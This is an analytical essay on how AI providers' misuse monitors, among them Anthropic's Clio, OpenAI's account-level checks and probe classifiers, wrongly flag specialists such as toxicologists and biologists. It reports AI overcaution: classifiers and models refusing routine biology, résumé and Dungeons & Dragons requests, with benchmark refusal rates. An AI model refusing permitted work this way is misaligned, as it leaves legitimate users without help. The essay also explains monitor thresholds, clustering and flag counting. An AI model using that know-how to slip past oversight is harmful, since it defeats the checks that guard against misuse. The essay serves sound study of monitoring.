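# Who Is Wrongly Flagged When Misuse Monitors Group Users by Topic

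## How misuse monitors group users by topic

Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, run misuse monitors, which are automated systems that read users' exchanges with a model and flag those that may serve harm. Suppose a toxicologist at a poison centre and a person who plans to poison a relative both ask, in the same words, how soon symptoms appear after an adult swallows oleander. A system that judges only the words has to treat them alike. If it flags both, it catches the would-be poisoner but wrongly flags the toxicologist. A wrong flag is a flag on a user who has no harmful purpose, even if the provider restricts the topic.

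The monitor has the question and the model's answer. It may also have the user's earlier conversations, if the provider keeps them, and a few facts about the account, such as a sudden jump in activity. It does not have the user's reasons or any record of what the user does afterward. A toxicologist can mention their profession, but a poisoner can claim the same one. Reading the answer more closely doesn't help much either, because the answer is dual-use (usable for both beneficial and harmful ends).

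A mark can lead to three different outcomes, which news reports and company documents tend not to distinguish. The model, or a filter around it, may refuse the request. The provider may flag the account, so that later requests get extra scrutiny or a staff member reads the conversations. Or the provider may ban the account. A toxicologist could have requests refused every week without ever being close to a ban.

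### From a text to a score

Many monitors begin with a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories such as allowed and restricted. It usually computes a score for each text and compares it with a threshold, a cut-off that the provider chooses. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also flags more legitimate users. The usual measure of this second effect is the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate users, or of legitimate requests, that the monitor flags. Which of the two a provider reports matters, because a user who sends thousands of requests has thousands of chances to be flagged.

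To compare texts with each other, a monitor needs an embedding, a list of numbers representing a text, computed so that texts with similar content lie close together. The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

To compare the two lists, the monitor multiplies them number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' vector lengths. A result of 1 means the lists point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

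Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, none of which has a plain meaning. This example uses just three, which measure how much a text concerns poisons, the human body and plants. The past queries of known poisoners average (2, 2, 1), a vector of length 3, and three new queries arrive.

| Sender | Query | Embedding | Similarity to past poisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be poisoner | Which part of an oleander is the most poisonous? | (2, 1, 2) | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
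| Toxicologist | How soon do symptoms appear after an adult swallows oleander? | (3, 6, 2) | 20 / (3 × 7) = 0.95 |
| Gardener | When should I prune my oleander? | (0, 0, 1) | 1 / (3 × 1) = 0.33 |

A cut-off of 0.8 flags the poisoner and the toxicologist but not the gardener, whereas a search for the word "oleander" would have flagged all three. At that cut-off, one of the two legitimate senders is flagged, so the false positive rate in this example is 50%. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 doesn't help, because the monitor would then miss the poisoner and still flag the toxicologist. The numbers are invented, but the problem is real because cosine similarity measures how closely a user's subject matter resembles that of known attackers, whatever the user's purpose. People who treat poisonings for a living may well score higher than an attacker who is trying to be discreet.

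Instead of using the list of known attackers, a provider can also have an algorithm sort all traffic into clusters, which are groups of conversations or users with similar content. Staff then look for clusters that seem suspicious.

### Clio, step by step

The most detailed public account of such a system is *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes the procedure down to the wording of the prompts. Anthropic built Clio to learn what people use Claude for, and its safety staff also use it to look for abuse.

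A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, first reads each conversation in a sample and summarizes what the user wanted overall in at most two sentences, leaving out names, places and all other proper nouns. It is prompted to assume neither good nor bad faith. The toxicologist's summary therefore omits the name of the hospital, and may also omit the profession, depending on what the model includes in its two sentences. Staff checked 200 summaries by hand and judged 96% accurate. The main failures came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary dropped some of the requests and typically kept the more harmful ones. This error would distort the summary of a long working session that included one restricted question.

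A second model turns each summary into an embedding of 768 numbers. An algorithm called k-means then groups the embeddings. It places a chosen number of centres, k, among them, assigns each conversation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes. Every conversation ends up in a cluster, even if it fits none of them well. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because attackers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed. Tamkin and colleagues describe the traffic as a continuum, without clean gaps between kinds of conversation, so the borders between clusters are partly arbitrary.

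Claude 3.5 Sonnet then receives 50 summaries from inside a cluster and 50 similar ones from just outside it, and writes a short description and a name of at most ten words. Further prompts arrange the clusters into a hierarchy. These prompts slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, to provide the specifics needed for enforcement. Each cluster has a single name, which the researchers concede may not fit every member.

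Clio sorts conversations by topic well and cheaply, at about $49 per 100,000 conversations. Reviewers found that on average about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. In tests on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right broad category when the topics were ordinary and 84% when they were concerning. The researchers attribute the drop partly to poorer test data. None of these tests measured whether the people in a cluster shared a purpose.

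In ordinary research runs, Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts, and analysts see only the cluster descriptions. In safety runs, Anthropic drops the minimum size and the final privacy audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. Anthropic's summary, *Clio* (2024), gives "incite hateful behavior" as an example of a cluster title that would attract attention. Designated members of the Trust and Safety team then read the underlying conversations, investigate the accounts, and act if they find a violation.

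One such investigation began with a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on one topic. No single conversation broke the rules. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* describes the network as an island on Clio's visual map. Anthropic concluded that it was a coordinated spam operation and removed the accounts. Anthropic also removed a group of accounts that used one identical, complicated prompt to obtain sexual role-play. It said it removed them because they were coordinated, since it does not generally remove an account for a single violation of its rule against sexual role-play.

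In both cases similarity was good evidence, because strangers rarely write the same elaborate prompt by chance. Toxicologists, however, often arrive at the same topics independently because those topics are their job. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot establish what a user intends, and that automatic bans based on clusters would ban some users who had broken no rule. Anthropic said in December 2024 that it took no automated enforcement action based on clusters alone.

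### The harmless clusters that classifiers flagged

Anthropic also used Clio to check its existing safety classifiers. The researchers took 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in autumn 2024 and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each a concern score, from 1 for completely benign to 5 for needing immediate review. They then compared each cluster's average concern score with the average rate at which the classifiers had flagged its conversations. The correlation was 0.71, so the concern scores account for about half (0.71 squared) of the variation in flag rates between clusters.

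The clusters with a high flag rate but a low concern score included job seekers asking for help with their résumés. The classifiers probably flagged these conversations because résumés are full of personal details, which also appear in attempts to track people. They also over-flagged programming questions that touched on security or networking, the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and advice on choosing a profile picture. They under-flagged a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, flagging only 31% of its conversations.

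Platformer described the Dungeons & Dragons problem as Claude refusing to answer, and reported that the Trust and Safety team later refined the classifiers. The paper describes the problem as flagging. A player might have seen a refusal, or might have received a good answer along with a flag they couldn't see. It is hard to tell from either account how often each happened.

This comparison is useful but limited. It checks the classifiers against another model's concern scores, which agreed fairly well with human rankings on 200 conversations (a rank correlation of 0.84). The scale itself depends partly on topic, since its example of a 3 is discussion of controversial subjects that could escalate. The bigger problem is that the method compares averages, so it exposes wrong flags only where most of a cluster is harmless. If a toxicologist is in a cluster with several poisoners, the classifiers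 flag the cluster and the concern score is also high, so no discrepancy appears. The method is good at finding errors like those with résumés and dragons, but it would tend to miss wrong flags on people in dual-use professions, and the paper gives no false positive rate that would show how common those are.

### What Anthropic has added since

Clio is two years old, and Anthropic has built around it. In February 2025, *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described a companion system in which a model condenses each exchange into a short structured summary. A second pass reads hundreds of these summaries, typically from a single user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with a harm rating and references to particular exchanges. The paper's motivating example is a request to click a button on a website, which could be software testing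 or one of thousands of clicks in an advertising fraud, and a reviewer can tell which only from the accumulated record.

A reviewer who finds the report worrying reads the exchanges it cites and a random sample of the user's other prompts. That sample is probably the toxicologist's best protection, since it would include the case notes and teaching slides as well as the questions about lethal doses. Staff rated 96% of the single-exchange summaries accurate enough for judging harm. Sumers and colleagues also compared the verdicts on whole users with the reviewers' own judgements, but published no figures for that comparison.

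According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), by August 2025 the company was using topic clusters alongside real-time classifiers, account-level enforcement, user summaries for computer use and cyber misuse, and threat intelligence (investigation of the most serious attackers). The newest layer looks for misuse across accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argued that judging each interaction separately and then discarding the data is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts. The company had therefore begun keeping data for 30 days, starting with the model Claude Fable 5. Under the new scheme for business customers, automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. This could help with wrong flags,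 because a hospital's reviewer, for example, can quickly find out whether the person asking about oleander works in the poison centre.

### OpenAI's checks on whole accounts

OpenAI has put more weight on the volume of risky requests from one account, partly because of its reasoning about biological weapons. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, reports that OpenAI and outside experts concluded that building such a weapon with AI help would take weeks or months of sustained interaction. The company therefore focused on patterns of prolonged malicious use rather than trying to block every potentially dangerous question. This reasoning seems right about attackers, but toxicologists may also ask about toxins for weeks or months as part of their work.

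OpenAI used an earlier version of this approach with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Its *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that looked for suspicious cybersecurity activity and sent the flagged traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. This kind of automatic transfer is called a fallback. OpenAI warned that the monitors might occasionally flag legitimate work, or work unrelated to cybersecurity, and said it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases.

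OpenAI still used account-level checks for GPT-5.6, applying extra scrutiny to all of a user's requests because of earlier ones. As of 27 June 2026, an OpenAI help page listed two triggers for an additional safety check. One was the content of the current request or response. The other was a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's automated systems judged potentially risky. In that case, checks could run on every request from the account, whatever the subject. A toxicologist who had spent the morning asking about poisoning cases might then wait longer in the afternoon for help with an expenses spreadsheet.

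If a response failed the check, the user saw a notice that the content could not be shown. Some users could choose to retry with a faster, weaker model, and OpenAI said this control would not switch models without telling them. The checks were temporary but had no fixed length, and further risky requests could extend them. OpenAI also planned to share the checks between ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so that activity in one would affect the other. It gave no figure for what counted as a high volume, and it said a notice did not by itself mean the user had broken its policies. In the terms used above, the account was flagged, not banned.

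The rule dates from June 2026. By 31 July the help page, by then titled OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer had the passage about checks on every request, though this doesn't establish that the checks had stopped. The safeguards that summer were deliberately strict. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the cyber safeguards for the largest GPT-5.6 model blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and acknowledged the friction for benign users.

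OpenAI applied the same idea in a different form in September. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained the model so that its refusals can become more conservative and cover a broader range of dual-use risks for users flagged as potentially high risk. If two toxicologists asked GPT-6 Astra the same question, it could answer one and refuse the other because the second had been flagged for asking too many similar questions before.

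### Four designs

Monitors differ mostly in how much they take in before they decide, and the public documents describe four designs.

The narrowest level of monitoring covers a single request, and both companies document it. OpenAI's version for GPT-5.6 includes classifiers that track the model's internal activity while it writes and can halt an unsafe answer. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, adds that a fast classifier first picks out anything on cybersecurity or biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the response is allowed. If NeuralTrust is right, the system chooses what to check by topic but decides what to block by something closer to content. A user wrongly blocked at this level loses one answer.

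A monitor can instead judge a whole conversation. The contents list of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card includes a "Conversation monitor", separate from "Actor Level Enforcement". The surrounding messages can clear the toxicologist by showing a case under treatment, or make the toxicologist look more suspicious if they include several alarming questions in a row.

The third design counts flags per account, and OpenAI publishes an outline of it for developers who build on its models. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, as of November 2026, the company sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high levels gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. The related rules in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* limit the loss to one person only if the organisation labels its users individually.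 Without those labels, a whole company could temporarily lose access because of one busy security tester. Counting also disadvantages heavy users, since someone who sends forty toxicology questions a day will accumulate flags faster than a poisoner who needs to send only three.

Grouping accounts is the widest design and has the fewest public details. Clio is the only documented system that groups by topic, and it groups conversations, which staff then link to accounts. Anthropic has not published the signals that its newer cross-account analysis uses. OpenAI describes systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations but does not say whether they also link different users. In the documents named here, neither company describes banning anyone solely for being in a cluster.

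The word "cluster" can mislead here because investigators use it in another sense. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a cluster is a set of criminal activity that analysts linked by the operators' methods and objectives, such as a shared sequence from stolen passwords to extortion. A security researcher could ask Claude about every technique in that sequence without having any connection to the operators.

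## How rare attackers and shared topics produce wrong flags

A monitor can have a very low false positive rate and still have very low precision, which is the share of flagged users who are attackers. This happens when the base rate, the share of attackers among all monitored users, is low.

### Precision when attackers are rare

Call the base rate b, the share of attackers whom the monitor flags d, and the false positive rate f. Out of N users, bN are attackers, and the monitor flags d × bN of them. The other (1 − b)N users are legitimate, and the monitor flags f × (1 − b)N of those. Dividing the flagged attackers by all flagged users cancels N and gives Bayes' rule for this case:

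precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

In an invented example, a provider has 10 million users. Of these, 1,000 are attackers and 50,000 are specialists, meaning legitimate users, such as toxicologists, who work on restricted topics.

| Group | Users | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Specialists | 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 |
| Ordinary users | 9,949,000 | 0.1% | 9,949 |
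| Total | 10,000,000 | 0.21% | 20,849 |

Of the 20,849 flagged accounts, 900 belong to attackers. Precision is therefore about 4.3%, and a staff member who opens flagged accounts at random will find about one attacker in every 23. The overall false positive rate is only 0.2%, so the provider could truthfully say that its monitor does not flag 99.8% of legitimate users. Specialists are 0.5% of users but receive half of the wrong flags.

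Improving the monitor for only one group of legitimate users would still leave most flags wrong. If it stopped flagging ordinary users, precision would rise only to about 8%, because the 10,000 specialists would still be flagged. Precision would be almost the same if it stopped flagging specialists instead. For half of all flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only 900 of the nearly 10 million legitimate users, or about one in 11,000.

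*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict a model's misconduct before it happens, uses the standard term for overlooking this problem, the base-rate fallacy. It assumes a base rate of 8%, the share of real-world queries that earlier studies found to be malicious. That figure counts queries, not users, and the benchmark uses it only as the closest available proxy for how often models misbehave. At 8%, the invented monitor would have a precision of about 98%, and the problem would nearly disappear. But people who want help poisoning someone are presumably much rarer. With 10,000 attackers in the example, precision would be 31%, and with 100 it would be below 0.5%.

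A provider can't learn the base rate by counting its own flags, either. In the example, it would count 20,849 suspects when there are 1,000 attackers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows more generally that when a language model labels content and violations are rare, the false positive rate dominates the error and inflates the measured prevalence. A company that treated every flagged user as an attacker could conclude that misuse was about 21 times as common as it is, and tighten the monitor in response.

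The same arithmetic applies to detectors whose error rates have been measured. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) studied AI agents that an outsider hijacks by planting instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. This threat differs from a user with bad intentions, but the formula for precision is the same. One of their detectors caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of the others. About half of the sessions in the test set were hijacked, which implies a precision of about 80%. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, precision would be 7.6%, with 12 false alarms for each correct one, and at 0.1% it would be 0.4%. The researchers also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that mixed both kinds of session, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the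 samples. Precision measured on such test sets is a poor guide to precision on a service where attackers are rare.

### Errors on people who share the attackers' topics

The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of plainly harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. At a 2% attack rate, the same detector with the same threshold would have a precision of 11.7% if all legitimate sessions were plainly harmless and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

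*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap between ordinary coding prompts and harmless cybersecurity requests in Google DeepMind's work on misuse monitoring for its Gemini models. The paper describes several probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. The probe the team selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of the coding prompts and 6.7% of the cybersecurity requests. Experts had assembled the cybersecurity set from questions about past security incidents, requests to check code for weaknesses, and queries from people learning the field. When the team instead used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier, it flagged 0.3% of the coding prompts and 14.1% of the cybersecurity requests, a 47-fold difference.

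Part of this gap comes from how Kramár and colleagues chose to set the threshold. They minimized a weighted sum of errors in which a wrong flag on ordinary traffic counts 50, a missed attack counts 5, and a wrong flag on a harmless security request counts 2. They explain that they want almost never to flag ordinary prompts, but that occasional errors on harmless security requests are "acceptable". These requests seem to have influenced the threshold even less than a weight of 2 suggests, because the paper's list of datasets shows none of them in the validation data used to set it, although the probe's training data did include such requests.

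I would expect most providers to make a similar choice.

Ordinary prompts make up nearly all traffic, so a company that wants the fewest wrong flags in total will protect them first. The result is still a disparate impact, which means that a rule burdens one group more than others even though it doesn't mention that group. Equalizing error rates would mean failing some other common measure of fairness, because several of these measures cannot all be met at once when groups contain different shares of attackers.

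Moving the threshold doesn't close the gap between ordinary prompts and harmless security requests. In an earlier version, the team gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. The same type of probe then flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts and 2.0% of harmless security requests. Both rates were lower, but the ratio stayed at about ten to one. The probe also missed more short attack prompts, 17% instead of 9%.

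The invented example assumes that specialists are 200 times as likely as ordinary users to be flagged, a much wider gap than any of these. If the gap were tenfold, with 1% of specialists and 0.1% of ordinary users flagged, specialists would receive only about 5% of the wrong flags. However, the measured rates are for single prompts or sessions, and some providers act on an account's accumulated record.

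### What happens when a provider counts flags

Suppose a provider ignores a single flag but scrutinizes an account more closely once it gets five in a month. Each user sends 200 requests a month. The monitor wrongly flags 1% of a specialist's requests and 0.1% of an ordinary user's, so the specialist averages two wrong flags a month and the ordinary user 0.2. OpenAI uses counts of this kind but has not published its limits, so these numbers are invented too.

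If each request carries the same small risk regardless of the others, the number of flags approximately follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ flags, the chance of at least five is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24)

For the specialist, λ = 2 and the bracket adds up to 7, which gives 1 − 0.1353 × 7, or about 5.3%. For the ordinary user, λ = 0.2 and the result is about 0.0002%.

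| Flags needed | Specialists who reach the limit | Ordinary users who reach it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 18% | 5 |
| 3 | 32% | 0.11% | 280 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 0.0002% | 23,000 |

The ratio grows because, when λ is small, the chance of k flags is roughly proportional to λᵏ, so each additional flag the provider requires multiplies the ratio again.

Among the 10 million users above, a limit of five would wrongly flag about 2,630 specialists and 22 ordinary users. The overall false positive rate would fall from 0.2% to 0.03%, and precision would rise to about 25% if the monitor still caught 900 attackers. Fewer specialists would be wrongly flagged than before, but they would account for 99% of the remaining wrong flags. The monitor probably would not still catch 900 attackers, because an attacker would have to average eight flags a month to reach the limit 90% of the time.

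A specialist who sends 400 requests a month instead of 200 has a 37% chance of reaching the limit in a given month. Even at 200 requests a month, nearly half of specialists would reach it at least once in a year, if the months are independent.

This model's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent, because real requests come in clusters. A toxicologist with a difficult case may ask ten related questions in an afternoon, and if the monitor wrongly flags one, it will probably wrongly flag the next. In an extreme case, each user's 200 requests would come in 20 batches of ten, and the monitor would flag either all of a batch or none of it. The average number of flags would stay the same, but one wrongly flagged batch would be enough to pass the limit. About 18% of specialists (9,100 people) and 2% of ordinary users (197,000 people) would pass it in a month. That gap is only ninefold,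 so the enormous ratio in the table depends on the monitor's errors being scattered across ordinary users' requests. A Dungeons & Dragons player who spends an evening on combat statistics may collect five flags as easily as a toxicologist does.

Some specialists are also flagged more often than others. If one in ten receives all the flags, on 10% of their requests, that person averages 20 flags a month and is almost certain to pass the limit. The same 10% of specialists would then be affected every month.

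A little evidence suggests that errors cluster within conversations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe built by the AI company Reflection AI on conversations divided into chunks, each holding one request, action or explanation. In conversations with no harmful content, the probe flagged 0.8% of chunks. The published counts imply about 13 labelled chunks per harmless conversation, so independent errors would have appeared in roughly 10% of those conversations, but the probe flagged only 5.4% of them. Differences in conversation length probably explain some of the shortfall, but several errors in the same conversation would also produce it.

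### Error budgets in research

Researchers often compare monitors by setting the highest false positive rate they will accept and measuring how many attacks each monitor catches within that limit. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) allows flags on up to 10% of harmless conversations. Alfano and colleagues set their probe to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, and also report a stricter setting of 1%.

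The Oxford team behind the 10% budget has a good reason for using a false positive budget. Misuse is common in a benchmark and rare in reality, so precision on the benchmark would mean little, whereas a false positive rate doesn't depend on how many attackers there are. But a 10% budget, applied to every legitimate user in the invented example, would mean a million wrong flags and a precision below 0.1%. Pramod and colleagues themselves caution against treating their headline scores as evidence that the monitors are ready to control real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on defences against prompts that trick a model into bypassing its safeguards, calls the false positive limits for real deployment "stringent".

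A limit on the share of conversations wrongly flagged also understates the share of people wrongly flagged. Someone who has 20 conversations a month, each with an independent 5% chance of a wrong flag, has a 64% chance of at least one wrong flag that month. At 10% per conversation, the chance is 88%.

Reflection AI's 5% figure applies to deliberately difficult material. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions between real users and AI agents, and 5.73% of 750 harmless cybersecurity requests from a test of unnecessary refusals. This is another tenfold gap, and it probably understates the difference, because a coding session could run to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), giving the probe many more chances to make a mistake than a single request.

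The 1% setting cut the rate for coding sessions to 0.09% and the rate for security requests to 2.0%. The rate for coding sessions fell by a larger factor, but 0.09% is just three sessions, too few for a reliable ratio. The share of harmful requests the probe caught in the same cybersecurity test also fell, from 79% to 68%.

### What counts as an error

Whether a flag on a toxicologist counts toward a false positive rate depends on how false positives are defined. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes them as cases "where classifiers fire on out-of-scope content". The scope is the set of topics Anthropic has decided to restrict, which for Claude Fable 5 includes toxicology. If a legitimate toxicologist asks about toxicology and the system passes the question to a weaker model, the classifier has worked as designed and Anthropic does not count a false positive.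 The toxicologist has still been wrongly flagged, because whether a flag is wrong depends on the user's purpose.

Anthropic similarly lists penetration testing, a cybersecurity practice in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems, among the activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. It acknowledges that this is part of security professionals' everyday work and that only context, such as who is asking and with what authorization, separates legitimate from harmful use. In that document, false positives are "genuinely benign prompts being blocked", which includes prompts that Anthropic would prefer to allow but blocks to be safe.

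Anthropic is not entirely consistent in how it uses the term "false positives". It also writes that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, knowing that this would cause many false positives among legitimate biology users. This use of the term is much closer to what a wrong flag means.

Defining errors by scope is reasonable because a reviewer can check from the text whether a question concerns toxicology, but not why someone asked it. Engineers also need a target they can measure, and retraining will not fix a block that the company intended. But people outside the engineering team can misread the number as a measure of how many legitimate users the monitor affects. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 flagged specialists in the invented example had asked about restricted topics. Counting by scope would reduce the false positives from 19,949 to 10,949 and raise the share of correct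 flags from 4.3% to 47%, even though the same people would be flagged. Restricting more topics would improve the figures further.

Some complaints, if accurate, describe errors under either definition. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable 5 rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post.

Reflection AI comes closer to judging by purpose. Alfano and colleagues treat penetration testing and network scanning as harmful only when someone uses them for offensive or malicious purposes, so flagging an honest tester would count as a false positive for their probe. However, the language model that applies the labels has to infer purpose from the text. If it cannot determine whether a passage is harmful, the passage is left unlabelled and excluded from the evaluation. Honest and malicious users probably look most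 alike in those passages, so the published error rates may leave out many of the hardest cases involving specialists.

The Oxford benchmark instead counts errors by outcome. Pramod and colleagues took conversations that turn harmful and wrote alternative versions in which the model refuses at the point where it would first have done something harmful. Even monitors told to judge the model's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these versions on most of the models tested. The researchers count those flags as false positives because the model did no harm. Many would be correct under a definition based on purpose, since the user did ask for something harmful. If a provider counts flags per account and includes refused requests, a toxicologist whose questions the model declines can end up with a flagged account without having received any restricted answers.

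## Biologists, toxicologists and clinicians

Toxicologists routinely write about lethal doses, routes of exposure and how long a poison takes to act. Virologists write about growing viruses, and emergency doctors about how much of a drug will kill someone. Most users come near a restricted topic by accident, but these people work on one every day, so their topics are close to those of known attackers. Rewording a question does little to change that, because the subject stays the same.

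Legitimate research can also involve the same work as misuse. Anthropic points out that a lab must grow a live pathogen to make a live vaccine, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Attackers can therefore present a dangerous task as ordinary research, and a monitor strict enough to catch them will also stop some legitimate researchers.

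### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Before Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When the company released the model in June 2026, it restricted most of biology and chemistry, because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research and because its models had become much better at real scientific tasks. Anthropic gave the example of the adeno-associated virus, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Its strongest models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's shell, without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

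Requests on these subjects went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic said the safeguards were too broad and that it accepted this to release Fable 5 quickly. In August it added that refining the classifier first would have meant withholding Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

Anthropic also reported that the safeguards across all topics triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate for biologists could be much higher. If biologists and clinicians accounted for 3% of sessions and lost access to Fable 5 in every one, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

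Complaints soon followed, including one from an anonymous biologist, who wrote in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that the safeguards kept even the simplest biological questions from reaching Fable 5, including questions about personal health problems and undergraduate coursework. The post gives no counts or transcripts, but Anthropic's August announcement supports the complaint because it lists lab results, symptoms and educational questions as areas where users would now see far fewer fallbacks.

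The effect of a flag depended on how a person reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead, and a notice explained the switch. Software built on Anthropic's API, the interface for developers, received an outright refusal, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Developers could set up a fallback, but doctors at a hospital whose software supplier had not done so would have received no answer, while a colleague using the app would have received one from Opus.

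### What the August update changed

In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Staff rewrote its constitution, the rules that separate restricted from allowed content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The new classifier still has a safety margin, so it blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

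A month later, in September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same figure more narrowly, as an 85% drop in flags on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If all biology fallbacks had fallen by 85% while the blocks on dual-use research stayed in place, then dual-use research made up at most about 15% of the fallbacks at launch, and the rest were requests that Anthropic did not want to restrict in the long run. The September figure does not support that conclusion because it leaves out professional requests.

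On either reading, toxicologists gained very little in their own field. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Fable 5.1 and 5.2 work the same way. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers all three versions, says that "a large fraction" of dual-use biology queries fall back to another model, and still advises against using the models for professional biology. Some dual-use questions evidently get through, but Anthropic has not published how many. Vetted life-science organisations can apply for a less restricted model, most recently *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

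The help page also explains that a user can trigger a block without asking about biology, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including uploaded files, search results and stored memory of earlier conversations. A doctor who uploads an overdose case and asks for help with the formatting could therefore be moved from Fable to Opus. The anonymous biologist had speculated that a history of interest in biology might be enough to get every query refused. Nobody has shown that this happens, but stored memory is one way it could. After a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and it may then fall back again because it still contains the original question.

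Anthropic bills users for biology requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point. It says the charge helps disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. If Anthropic is using its August definition, that rate leaves out blocked toxicology questions, even though toxicologists still pay for them.

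### Routine tasks and hidden hazards

The Fable figures come from the company that built the safeguards and cover only its own products. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside comparison. It tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on the kind of work biologists do. Fourteen specialists wrote the 107 tasks, most of them with attached data files.

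Of these, 61 are routine tasks adapted from published research. One is a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, a step toward an antivenom. The other 46 are red-team tasks, fictional requests that conceal a hazard. One is a request for help producing the protein in an attached file, and only someone who examines the sequence will discover that the protein is a toxin.

The researchers ran each task three times on 16 configurations. A configuration is a model combined with a harness, the software that lets it open files and use tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, which contained hidden hazards. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. Each task also had a biosafety level, which rates how strictly a laboratory must contain an organism. The gap in refusal rates grew from level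 1 to level 3, but there were too few level 4 tasks to judge.

Most refusals came from the provider's filter, which blocked the request before the model could act on it. GPT-5.5 declined 4% of routine tasks, but OpenAI's filter had already blocked another 40%. Claude Opus models refused the most in both sets, including Opus 4.8, which answered biology questions in place of Fable 5 at launch. Anthropic had called a fallback to Opus a far better experience than a refusal. That is surely true for a question about symptoms, but Opus might also have refused to help someone designing an antivenom.

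Wintermute and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of performing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of red-team tasks, up from 13%. The researchers take this as a tentative sign that reasoning about the biology helps. But GPT-5.5 also refused more routine tasks, up to 20% in one configuration, so some of the improvement may just be greater caution. The researchers had told the models that a task might raise a biosecurity concern, which would encourage caution.

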